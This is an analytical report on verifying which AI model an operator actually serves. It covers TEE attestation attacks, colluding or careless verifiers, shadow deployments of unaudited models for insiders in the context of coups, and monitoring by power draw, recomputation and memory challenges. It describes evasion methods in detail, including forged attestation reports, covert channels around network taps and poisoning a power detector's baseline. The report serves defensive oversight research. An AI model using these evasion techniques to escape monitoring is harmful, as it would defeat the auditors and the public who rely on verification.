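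Cost is not much of an obstacle either. An earlier estimate put the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, and DDRop costs less than $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Few people have the necessary expertise yet, but a company able to train a large model could hire them.

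### Machines in someone else's building

The usual answer is to run the service where the operator can't physically access the machines. Flashbots, an R&D organisation that works on the Ethereum blockchain, gave this answer after TEE.fail.

Flashbots helps develop BuilderNet, a network whose operators use TDX machines to assemble transactions into blocks. An operator who could see the transactions early could profit by trading ahead of them, and Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could do this without detection. This example does not involve an AI model, but an operator who can fake a BuilderNet machine could fake a machine running an audited model in the same way.

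Flashbots replied that the researchers had attacked a test system in a laboratory. Operators on the real network must use approved cloud providers, where they have no physical access to the servers. BuilderNet also accepts machines only from a list of approved internet addresses, so a forged report from a laboratory would not be enough to join. Flashbots therefore saw no need to change the system.

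This is a good answer if the operator and the cloud company are independent. An AI company that rents ordinary virtual machines does not control the building, the hypervisor or the start-up firmware, so it could not use Fabricked or Mior either. But the arrangement shifts trust to the cloud company, which could help the operator or act alone.

The reply fails when the operator runs its own data centres. Meta, for instance, owns the machines behind WhatsApp's AI service. A rule that the machines must be in a Meta data centre would stop outsiders with stolen keys, but not Meta. A list of approved internet addresses would not stop Meta either, because Meta assigns the addresses on its own network.

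This protection is even weaker against a state. A government might run the data centre itself, order a cloud company to give it access, or intercept servers during delivery. The company may have no legal way to refuse. If two states agreed to use only approved models, neither could reasonably rely on a cloud company under the other's control.

Flashbots is also working on Proof-of-Cloud, which would let any machine join if it could prove it was in an approved data centre. This would help against forged reports from elsewhere, but it would not detect an attack by the people who run the approved data centre.

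### Patch levels that old firmware cannot fake

To reject machines that lack fixes for known flaws, clients need a patch level that vulnerable firmware can't falsify.

The Trail of Bits review of WhatsApp's system found that the client relied on the patch level stated in the attestation report (TOB-WAPI-8). Firmware helps produce that report, so someone who had compromised an old version could make the report show a newer patch level. Hess and colleagues treated this as a privacy problem, since the client might send messages to a machine with known flaws. If one of those flaws allowed a false measurement, the machine could also serve an unaudited model.

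AMD's certificates let a client detect a report that overstates the firmware's patch level. Each AMD chip derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the current patch level, and firmware at an older level cannot obtain the key for a newer one. AMD issues a separate certificate for each key and includes the patch level in it. The client should therefore check that the level in the report matches the level in the certificate and meets the client's required minimum.

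For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists level 5 as the minimum with the fix for Fabricked on its EPYC 9005 servers. Firmware at level 4 could write "5" in its report, but its certificate would still show 4, and the client would refuse to connect.

A client cannot confirm every fix from version numbers alone. For Fabricked on the older EPYC 7003 servers, AMD lists a mitigation bit as well as a minimum level. For the flaw it announced in August 2026, AMD points to a status bit and notes that one update did not change the bootloader's version number, so a client that compared only that number would not detect the fix. A status bit is weaker evidence than a certificate, since it presumably comes from the firmware that the client is trying to check.

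Clients also cannot require a fix that has not been released. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the first fixes came out in late November, so even fully updated machines were vulnerable for those three months. The Mior flaw became public before AMD had supplied all the firmware it had planned. A strict client would have to reject every affected server until the update arrived, which could take much of a service offline.

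New flaws appear often enough to make this a regular problem. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's November 2026 advisories. Some were critical flaws in software for Intel TDX, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable. Patch checks also don't stop WireTap, TEE.fail or DDRop, which exploit properties of the hardware.

### Lists of permitted chips

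Finding TOB-WAPI-10 was that WhatsApp's client accepted a valid report from any genuine AMD processor of the right kind, including one that an attacker had bought and tampered with at home. This meant attestation did not control which machines could join the service. As with the patch levels, the immediate danger was to private messages, but a tampered machine could also have served a different model.

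The repair is to accept only chips on a published list. The benefit can be large. If each chip has a small, independent chance *p* of losing its signing key, the chance that at least one of *n* accepted chips has done so is

P(at least one stolen key) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the chance *p* that a given chip's key has been stolen is one in 100,000, a client that accepts any of a million chips would almost certainly accept at least one with a stolen key. If the client accepts only 1,000 listed chips, the chance falls to about 1%.

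That calculation applies to outside attackers. An operator can tamper with one of its own listed chips, and the chip's presence on the list will make it look more trustworthy.

An outside party that approves the chips therefore needs to know how the operator handles them. Chuang and colleagues suggest admitting only processors known to be in physically secure places. An auditor could inspect each server before adding its chip to a public log. If a technician later opened the server, the auditor would remove the chip from the log until somebody had inspected the server again. Replacing a faulty memory module would involve the auditor, making repairs slower and more expensive.

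### Custody, tamper evidence and revocation

The strongest physical protection is to give a third party custody of the machines. The operator could send the machines encrypted weights and requests but could not enter the room alone. For an agreement between states, inspectors from both sides could jointly hold the keys to the building.

Custody has to begin before the machines reach the building, because someone could tamper with them in transit. It also has to cover the hypervisor and start-up firmware, because a locked room would not have prevented Fabricked or Mior if the operator could still change that software remotely. A custodian with this much control has most of the access that a dishonest operator would have had, so users need some reason to think the custodian will not cooperate with the operator.

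Detecting tampering is cheaper than preventing it. Seals, sensors and cameras can show that somebody opened a server, but someone other than the operator has to examine them, and the time between inspections matters. De Meulemeester and colleagues' device takes minutes to install, so with monthly visits and no seals, an operator could install it, use it and remove it before the next visit. Seals would show that the server had been opened, but possibly weeks after users had received false answers.

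A stolen signing key continues to work after the device is removed. Auditors who find a broken seal should therefore treat the chip's key as stolen and stop accepting it, even if they find nothing inside the server.

The manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, and every client that checks for revoked certificates and fails closed will then reject the chip's reports. But the manufacturer will struggle to identify the chip, because a report signed with a stolen key looks the same as a real one and an operator has no reason to admit the theft. The manufacturer could instead revoke a whole generation of vulnerable processors, but this would shut down every honest service that uses them.

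Revoking a key also casts doubt on earlier receipts signed with it. If auditors discover in June that a key has leaked, they may not know whether the leak happened in January or May. Receipts published in a transparency log before the operator could have obtained the key remain useful. The rest need supporting evidence, such as tests of the model's answers.

Better hardware would reduce the need for other safeguards against forged reports. Flashbots has started working on TEEs that withstand physical attacks and supply-chain tampering, and it suggests open chip designs that outsiders could examine. Neither would protect the processors that AI companies already own.

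### Requiring two chip makers to agree

A client can avoid depending on one manufacturer by requiring two machines with processors from different manufacturers. Each machine attests that it is running the audited weights, receives the same request and signs its result. The client accepts an answer only if the two results match, so an operator has to defeat attestation on both machines to substitute a model.

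This makes secrets less safe, because both machines need the user's prompt and the model's weights in readable form. An attacker who wants to steal them only has to break into one. Suppose the operator has an independent chance *p* of compromising each maker's machine, and that a compromise allows it both to forge reports and to read data. With *k* makers, the chances are

P(false answer accepted) = *p*ᵏ and P(secrets exposed) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

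If *p* is 10%:

| Makers that must agree | False answer accepted | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |

Using hardware from two makers therefore suits a service where correct answers matter more than secrecy, such as a public agency using an open model to apply published rules. It is a worse choice for a service that handles medical questions or a company's secret weights.

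The benefit also depends on the failures being independent. TEE.fail and DDRop both affect Intel and AMD processors, so an operator with both machines in one building could tamper with both, and a second maker might add very little. Placing the machines with separate custodians would help more than buying different processors. If both machines use NVIDIA GPUs, those are another shared weakness.

Comparing the answers is hard because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. The second machine could instead check how likely the first machine's answer is under the audited weights, but, like other output tests, this could miss a model closely related to the audited one.

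The second machine could also check only a random 5% of answers, after the first machine has committed to them. It would then see only 5% of prompts, although it would still need all the weights. An operator that substituted 50 answers would escape every check about 8% of the time. One that substituted a single answer would escape 95% of the time, so a targeted user would need the second machine to check every answer.

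## Verifiers who collude or do not check

Even a genuine report from an intact chip protects users only if somebody checks it honestly and the client refuses to connect when the check fails. Several parties share this work, and any of them may collude by vouching for a machine or model they know is wrong. An honest party may also neglect the work by skipping a check or looking in the wrong place. Collusion calls for verifiers with different interests, while better software and paid reviewers can reduce neglect.

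### Five parties and what each could falsify

| Party | What it could falsify alone | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, which certifies signing keys | A whole report, by certifying a key that belongs to no real TEE | Almost nobody, except through tests of the model's answers |
| Appraisal service, which reads reports for others | The verdict on a report | Anyone who has the original report |
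| Whoever sets the reference values | The list of approved software | Anyone who can rebuild and read the software |
| Auditor | The test results, or the hash of the model tested | A second auditor with access to the weights |
| Author of the client | The "verified" message that users see | Anyone who reads the client's code or uses another client |

The chip maker has the most power because its false report would deceive the other four even if they were honest and careful.

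One company often has several of these roles. NEAR AI runs its machines, publishes their configurations, and wrote *nearai-cloud-verifier*, a tool for checking them. Customers can read the tool's code, but those who run it without reading it are relying on the operator to check itself.

### NEAR AI's move to Intel Trust Authority

In August 2026, NEAR AI (2026) announced that Intel would also appraise its reports. It acknowledged that in most services of this kind, the company that runs the machines also checks the evidence, and customers have to accept the result. Its new arrangement uses Intel Trust Authority, a free online service that Intel describes as a neutral third-party verifier:

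1. A NEAR AI machine produces a report, and NEAR AI sends it to Intel.
2. Intel checks the signatures and compares the machine's firmware with Intel's own reference values.
3. Intel signs a token, a short statement of its verdict, that the customer's software can check.
4. NEAR AI continues to publish the original evidence for anyone who wants to repeat the check.

This separates the operator from the appraiser. If a customer requires Intel's token, NEAR AI can't simply declare that an ordinary server is a TEE.

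With Intel's appraisal service, the appraiser is also the chip maker. Intel makes the processors, certifies their keys, sets the reference values for their firmware and now appraises the attestation reports. If Intel certified a false key, its service could confirm the resulting report. NEAR AI says that the chain of trust now ends at the manufacturer. Customers already had to trust Intel's keys, so the service protects them better against a dishonest operator and about as well as before against a dishonest Intel.

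Intel's token also doesn't show which model is running. The token fields listed in Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) include measurements of the virtual machine's firmware, operating system and application, but not of a model. The measured software could put a hash of the weights in an optional data field. Intel would confirm that this data belonged to the report, but someone else would have to compare the hash with an auditor's record.

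Customers can write a policy listing the measurements they require, but a valid token does not mean that the machine met it. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) explains that, by default, the service signs a token even if the machine fails the policy or there is no policy. The customer's software has to check the token's record of which policies matched. A sample token in Intel's documentation includes a GPU whose measurements did not match. Intel warns customers never to rely solely on its built-in policy, which does not determine whether a machine is trustworthy.

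If a client checked only for Intel's signature, an operator could show it a valid token for a machine running unapproved software. To prevent this, an auditor can publish a policy that names the approved software. Intel includes a hash of each policy in the token, so the client can accept only the auditor's policy. The customer should also turn on the option that stops Intel from issuing a token when a policy check fails.

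### Who checks Intel's service

Intel lets customers audit its appraisal service. The programs that produce tokens run in Intel's SGX TEEs, and a ledger stores their attestations. With Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024), a customer can look up the programs that produced a token and compare their measurements with a list of permitted versions.

This could expose an employee who had secretly altered the service. It does little to protect against Intel itself, because Intel supplies the tool, the permitted list, the TEEs and the server that provides the certificates. The records also last only two years, so an auditor investigating an older answer would need to have saved them.

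Intel's service normally forwards the GPUs' reports to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's verdict in the token, according to Intel (2026). A newer option checks the reports locally but still uses NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status, so in both cases each chip maker vouches for its own chips.

### Verdicts with unchecked signatures

Phala had adopted the same Intel service by March. Phala (2026) called Intel's token an authoritative proof and said its verification software used the service. But in May, *Is private inference real yet?* reported that this software read Intel and NVIDIA tokens with signature checking turned off.

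The software had no proof of who had written the verdict, so anyone who could alter a token before it arrived could have changed a failure into a pass. An encrypted connection provides some protection if the software gets the token directly from Intel. But if the token comes through the operator, the operator can write its own verdict. The registry contains no report that anyone did this.

The software is meant to protect private prompts, so the immediate danger was that they would be exposed. A false pass would also let an unapproved machine answer with any model. The fix is to check every signature with a key obtained independently of the token. Intel's tokens contain an address for the key, but Intel recommends ignoring that address and downloading the key from Intel's known address.

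The sample results in Phala's *Confidential Service Verifier Python SDK* include a field called "model_verified" with the value "true", although none of the samples contains a hash of the weights. This label is misleading because a user could reasonably think the software had identified the model.

Clients for Venice's service had similar gaps. By default, the open-source library *venice-e2ee* did not check the chain of signatures on Intel's reports, the GPU's attestation or the software measurements. Venice had not published expected measurements, so the library had nothing to compare the reported ones with. The library did check the nonce and reject debugging mode, but because it did not check the signatures, a false report could contain acceptable values for both. Venice recommends that production clients check reports themselves, but its documentation also treats its own server's results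 as sufficient for basic verification.

Software can prevent this kind of neglect by treating a check that never ran as a failure. *bitrouter-attestation*, a client component, starts with every mandatory check marked as not passed and accepts a machine only when all of them have succeeded.

### The Venice flaw that four reviews missed

People can miss a flaw even when they are looking for one. In November, a security researcher known as KTibow reported a weakness in Venice's end-to-end encryption. Miller reports that volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing it. Miller did one of those reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program for connecting to Venice, did two.

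This privacy flaw let an insider at Venice swap the key used to encrypt answers, and so read or replace them, because the client sent that key outside the encrypted part of its request. Venice's server rewrote the unencrypted part every time, and the TEE could not confirm that the key came from the user. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction into a conversation, which would change the served system even if the model stayed the same. Putting that key inside the encrypted part of the request would stop Venice's server from replacing it. The client also needs to authenticate each message and answer to detect other changes.

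The four reviews are weaker evidence than four independent reviews would be, because two had the same author and all four covered the same code. If each had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. Bednar also used AI models in his August audit, and reviewers who use the same models may miss the same flaws.

The reviews did find other serious problems. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar lists a gateway that recorded when its checks of the next machine failed but did not stop the request. In a summary posted under the name Juraj (2026), he adds that Venice's service rejected the client setting that would have made the gateway block requests when those checks failed.

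Bednar also found that no measurement covered the model's weights or the software serving them. He left the weights off his list of privacy problems because a swapped model gives worse answers but doesn't leak the user's text. That is reasonable for a privacy review, but someone who read only his privacy verdict could wrongly assume he had confirmed which model was running.

These volunteers reviewed a service that people already used, whereas Meta paid Trail of Bits to review WhatsApp's system before launch. Miller knows of no private AI provider that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in this software. Such bug bounties would give researchers a reason to re-examine code that others had already approved.

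### Would a chip maker help an operator cheat?

A chip maker such as Intel could collude with a provider by giving it a key or certificate that would validate any report. Bednar thinks this is implausible for the small providers he examined, such as Phala, Venice and Maple, because they have little to offer and discovery would destroy Intel's reputation.

Gloria Z thinks vendor collusion "may not be so far-fetched" when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake. She also thinks parties to an international treaty probably could not accept relying only on chip makers from one country.

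Both arguments are convincing for the cases they address. Bednar's depends on a small reward and a serious risk of discovery. But a government could force a company to cooperate and forbid it to tell anyone. The risk of discovery may also be lower than Bednar suggests, because a report signed with a falsely certified key would look genuine. His argument is also weaker when the operator is a large AI developer, since a chip maker has more reason to please one of its biggest customers.

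Buying from several chip makers may not solve the problem. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in Santa Clara, California, so the same government has authority over all three. Intel also does not offer Trust Authority to customers in China, so a Chinese inspector checking an American company's promises would need another way to appraise the reports.

### Who hires the auditor

The auditor's independence also matters, because attestation can only show that a service is running what the auditor approved. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

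*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies will hire the auditors themselves, under voluntary pledges with no deadline for the auditors to finish. The other commitments concern internal safety teams, technical controls and a review by each company's board. None requires a company to publish a hash of the audited model or prove that it serves that model to the public.

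An auditor paid by the company has a reason to avoid findings that could put its next contract at risk. The company can also limit what an honest auditor sees, for example by providing one set of weights for testing but no access to the machines that serve customers. The auditor could then write an accurate report that does not cover whether the company serves customers a different model.

A better contract would let the auditor publish the model's hash, the settings it tested and any limits on what it could access. A regulator could choose the auditor and have the company pay, so that the auditor would not lose a client by writing a critical report. The regulator could still pressure the auditor, which is a serious concern if the government wants a secret model.

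### The chance that every verifier fails

Suppose three verifiers each have an independent 20% chance of being corrupt, and an honest verifier always objects to a bad machine. If the client refuses to connect when any verifier objects, the operator can use a bad machine only if all three are corrupt. The chance of this is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that one authority compels all three to approve the machine. With *c* as the chance of compulsion, *p* as each verifier's own chance of corruption and *k* as the number of verifiers:

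P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ᵏ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the authority, so adding verifiers under it barely helps. Spreading them across jurisdictions helps more. The table assumes that each authority has an independent 5% chance of compelling the verifiers under it:

| Arrangement | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three verifiers, with no authority able to compel them | 0.8% |
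| Three verifiers under one authority | 5.8% |
| Five verifiers under one authority | 5.0% |
| Three verifiers, two under one authority and one under another | 2.1% |
| Three verifiers under three authorities | 1.4% |

Allied governments might act together, in which case the last two rows are too optimistic.

Neglect can matter even more than collusion. If each honest verifier also has an independent 30% chance of missing the problem, each verifier's chance of failing rises to 44%. Even without compulsion, all three then fail 8.5% of the time, more than ten times the original figure.

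Requiring every verifier's approval also means rejecting more good machines. If each verifier wrongly rejects 1% of good machines, three independent verifiers will together reject about 3%. The calculation works only if the verifiers base their decisions on separate evidence. If all three rely on a report from the same chip maker, they can all accept the same false key.

### Letting outsiders repeat the checks

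Publishing the original reports makes it risky for an appraisal service to lie, because anyone can compare its verdict with the evidence. For this to work, the published evidence has to be complete. Bednar found that the gateway on Venice's route did not publish the random challenge it had sent to the next machine, so outsiders could not prove that the machine's report was current. Publishing the challenge with the report would fix this.

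Outside witnesses can stop the keeper of a transparency log from showing different versions to different people by comparing and signing the log's current state. A client could require signatures from two of three witnesses in different countries before it accepted an entry. The keeper would then need help from at least one witness to show two clients conflicting histories.

NEAR AI already records changes to its approved configurations on Base, a public blockchain. According to the registry, however, the entry for the service that supplies the machines' secrets was blank in May, so outsiders could not use the blockchain to confirm where that service's public key came from.

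Chip makers could keep similar logs of the keys they certify. If clients rejected any key missing from the log, a maker could no longer certify extra keys in secret, and auditors could compare the number of entries with the number of chips made. The log would not reveal whether someone had copied a key from a real chip. Gloria Z suggests physically unclonable functions, which derive a secret key from tiny differences between chips, so the factory would not have to create and install it. The maker would still have to certify the matching public key, so a log would remain useful.

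Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust whoever sets the reference values, but many projects can't yet offer them. Gloria Z notes that projects commonly have an outside service, such as GitHub Actions, build the software and certify the result instead, which adds another party that could make a false statement. On Venice's route, the gateway compiled its code at start-up using stored files that the measurement did not cover. Building the software beforehand and measuring the finished program would remove that gap.

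The client needs the same scrutiny, because it decides whether a failed check stops the request. An auditor can build it from source and test it with invalid reports, including one with a bad signature and one from a machine that does not meet the required policy. If the client accepts either, users should not rely on it until its author fixes the fault.

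## A second deployment for willing insiders

A minister or a chief executive could use an unaudited model on a machine that no auditor knows about. Such a shadow deployment could exist even if the hardware is sound, the verifiers are honest, and every member of the public gets answers from the audited model. Its users know the model is unaudited and want to use it, so they have no reason to report it.

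This substitution involves no privacy failure. Strong privacy can even help the insiders, because the isolation that hides a customer's prompts from the operator also hides an official's prompts from an auditor.

### Why secret access matters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. A coup fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to follow orders or keep offices running. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group would no longer need their consent.

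Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could fill institutions with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a widely used model. Or a few people could have exclusive access to powerful abilities, such as planning or hacking. A shadow deployment provides that exclusive access, and the people who might resist don't know what abilities they face.

A hidden model is probably less dangerous in a competitive market, because insiders' exclusive access to a stronger model may not last. If rival companies sell models of similar strength, insiders gain little extra capability. They could still have an advantage, though, because a hidden model would accept some requests that public models refuse.

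Another reply is that a leader with a brilliant secret adviser still has to persuade people, including troops, to act. Davidson and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where AI already runs weapons, police systems or large parts of the civil service, and weaker where people still do that work. Even there, good advice could help a leader choose whom to promote, pay off or dismiss.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. That remedy depends on those groups knowing that the capabilities exist.

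### Declared and undeclared access

Developers sometimes openly give selected users a version of a model that the public does not get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. According to Anthropic, the earlier Mythos 5 had safeguards lifted in some areas and went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

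This is declared access, meaning outsiders know that the second version exists and what it is for. An auditor can ask to test both versions and publish a record for each, and a client can then check which one it has reached. With undeclared access, the auditor doesn't know there is a second version to ask about.

An operator can also use declared access to hide undeclared access. It could add an official to a list of approved security researchers, or run a third, unaudited version under the name of the second. An auditor therefore needs a reference value for every deployment and a list of the organisations that use each one. Publishing the full list might help attackers, but a body independent of both the company and the government could still inspect it.

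The pairing of Fable and Mythos also suggests that a hidden model could differ very little from the public one. If an operator's safeguards are filters outside the weights, a hidden version without those filters would have the same hash, need the same memory and draw almost the same power, so several of the checks below could not tell the two apart.

### One report per virtual machine

The hardware isolates virtual machines from each other, so a valid report from one does not cover a second one on the same server. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one virtual machine and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan".

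The auditor could require every machine to attest and every report to identify the machine's GPUs, then compare those GPUs with a list of all the chips in the building and investigate any that no report included. But the operator could reassign a GPU to a different machine an hour after a report, so the reports would have to cover every hour. A measured hypervisor that started only listed machines would narrow this gap, as long as the operator couldn't forge its report. Neither method would cover a chip missing from the auditor's list of chips.

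### What 1% of a data centre could do

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hides 1% of them, those 100 GPUs can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. At full speed throughout, they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At 20% of full speed, they would take about 19 months.

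Serving an existing model requires much less computing than training a new one. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters in use for each token, and each parameter needs about two operations. That makes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 20% utilisation, the 100 chips produce

(100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2) / (2 × 10¹¹) = 100,000 tokens a second,

or 8.64 billion tokens a day. The number of people this could serve depends on how they use the model:

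| Assumed use per person | Tokens per person per day | People served |
|---|---|---|
| 50 exchanges of 5,000 tokens each, including the text the model reads | 250,000 | About 35,000 |
| One AI agent working all day at 50 tokens a second | 4.3 million | 2,000 |
| Twenty such agents working all day | 86 million | 100 |

These figures assume demand is spread evenly over the day. If everyone in the first row worked the same eight hours, the chips could serve about 11,500 people.

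A small circle of insiders would need far less than 1% of the data centre. A hundred people using the model as in the first row would need 289 tokens a second on average, which is less than a third of what one of these chips produces. In practice they would need more than one chip, because the weights of a large model don't fit in one chip's memory. If a server with eight GPUs can hold the weights, the insiders need only 0.08% of the data centre. A method that reliably detects secret training could therefore easily miss a model that secretly serves a few insiders.

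### Declaring every chip and workload

Most proposals begin with the operator declaring its chips and what each one does. Gloria Z divides the verifier's work into three parts: checking that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations leave nothing out. She thinks the last check has "no settled design".

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier confirms a sample of the entries. The data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult even for large training runs, partly because rerunning a sample requires computers that both sides trust.

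The margin for unexplained chip-hours is much tighter for a secret adviser. The 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the insiders' server uses 192. Repairs, restarts and idle periods could easily take up more than that. To reveal the server, the registry would have to account for almost every chip-hour, and an operator could still hide the server by reporting it as broken.

The verifier also has to look for chips that nobody declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests inspecting suspected sites, examining suppliers' records, and checking buildings during construction for hidden rooms. It also suggests using satellite images, including infrared ones, and public information such as social media posts. These methods are best at finding whole data centres. A single server could stand in an ordinary office building, where only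 the supplier's records or an informant would be likely to reveal it.

### What power measurements can show

The operator's software can't alter the readings of a meter outside the chip. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy only loosely limits hidden work. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

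Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. An honest run of that work could cost anywhere from *r*_low to *r*_high per operation, and hidden work costs at least *r*_hidden. Leaving out variation in cooling and other overheads, the hidden share of capacity can be as large as

*h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden.

If the declared work uses half the machine and takes between 1.0 and 1.4 units per operation, while hidden work takes 0.8, the operator can hide work equal to 25% of capacity (0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8). The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

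Kimpson and colleagues calculated that hidden work on NVIDIA A100 GPUs could, in the worst case, reach 116% of declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that hid at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. With 10,000 chips, that would still allow hidden work equal to the capacity of 590 chips, or more than 70 servers like the insiders'.

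The pattern of the current over time is more informative. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the current patterns of declared work, including generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, although none of the examples it learned from included training. When training alternated with declared text generation, the program detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

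Kimpson didn't test whether the sensor could detect an unaudited model answering questions. The program can tell text generation from idleness, so it would probably catch a server generating text when it was supposed to be idle. It would probably miss an unaudited model answering insiders on a server declared to be answering the public, because two models of the same design do nearly the same arithmetic. The experiment also used one chip and one small model, with 168 million parameters.

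The operator could also corrupt the recordings that define normal behaviour. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed all the training in the hardest case and raised no extra alarms on honest work. An operator that ran its hidden model while the verifier was recording might evade detection in the same way. Verifiers should supervise the recording and later run known forbidden work to check that it triggers the alarm.

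Measuring a whole building's power would be cheaper than fitting a sensor to every chip, but it is better suited to detecting training than serving. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rise and fall in power that occurs when many chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. It used simulated data, and in a measurement on a single A100, the rhythm changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. There is no reason to expect this rhythm from a server that answers scattered questions from a few officials.

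### Recomputing randomly chosen requests

The most detailed protocol is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper about agreements between rival states. Cankaya assumes that the operator may be a government working with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier may try to steal the operator's secrets. Neither side would trust the other's chips, so the protocol doesn't rely on TEEs.

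The protocol works as follows:

1. Requests enter a group of monitored machines over a network link, and answers leave over the same link. A simple device called a tap copies all the traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives the same hashes and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, which states which hashes belong to which requests, answers and files.
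4. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching traffic to a sealed group of computers inside its own building.
5. Those computers check the traffic against the hashes, run the declared model again and compare the answers.
6. The group includes at least three separate systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the building only if they agree.

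The operator can't rewrite a conversation after learning that the verifier has chosen it, because the hash would no longer match. If the insiders' questions pass through the tap and the operator labels them as ordinary requests, rerunning the audited model on them will produce different answers.

The comparison needs exact answers, but machines round differently. Cankaya addresses this by recording the type of hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the machine processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment during serving. Cankaya has demonstrated exact recomputation for Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

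Random checks are cheap at catching common violations, but a small circle of insiders makes up very little of the traffic. Cankaya's example of a fleet serving a very large model has 200,000 GPUs and answers about 170 million requests a day. The hundred insiders above would add 5,000 requests, or one in 34,000. If every recomputation of an insider's answer exposes the substitution, the time needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is:

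| Requests recomputed per day | Share of all requests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 1 in 160,000 | 94 days |
| 10,800 | 1 in 16,000 | 9 days |
| 108,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 day |

Even the rate in the last row requires repeating less than 0.1% of the fleet's work, though exact recomputation currently takes longer than the original calculation. Cankaya's alternative, a cryptographic proof for each request, would need about 10,000 GPUs, or 5% of the fleet, to reach the same rate.

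Cankaya expects these checks to deter cheating, because a party that wants to stay in an agreement loses a great deal if it is caught even once. They may not deter someone planning to seize power. If the plan takes a month, a check that needs 94 days is too slow, and after a successful coup the plotters might control whoever would have punished them. If the verifier is a rival state, it might detect the hidden model and not tell the citizens the model threatens, so the results should also go to other bodies, such as a legislature or a court.

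### Traffic that avoids the tap

The table applies only if the insiders' traffic passes through the tap. An operator could try to send it by radio, through the power lines or inside routine maintenance traffic. Cankaya proposes electrical filters, jamming and monitored enclosures, but considers keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second much more achievable than removing them entirely.

That limit works well against training and mass use, but text needs few bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 takes 17 bits, so a hidden channel carrying 1,000 bits a second could deliver 59 tokens a second, enough for about 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each day. This is twice what the hundred insiders need for their 5,000 exchanges, although their questions would also use some of the capacity. An official could also sit at a terminal inside the building, which is why Cankaya's design requires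 continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and the devices they touch.

Getting the hidden model into the building through such a channel is much harder. At 1,000 bits a second, sending 500 gigabytes of weights would take more than a century. A 100-megabyte add-on that changed how the audited model behaved would take only nine days, and switching off an external filter might need only a short command. Strict control of traffic could therefore keep out a new model but still let in changes to the approved one.

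### Testing what is in memory

A hidden model that is already inside has to be stored somewhere. A verifier can try to find it with memory challenges, which are timed queries about the contents of a machine's memory. The verifier might send random data to fill all the memory that the declared work doesn't need, then request values from random positions. If the operator has overwritten 10% of that data with another model, 29 queries give a 95% chance of hitting an overwritten part.

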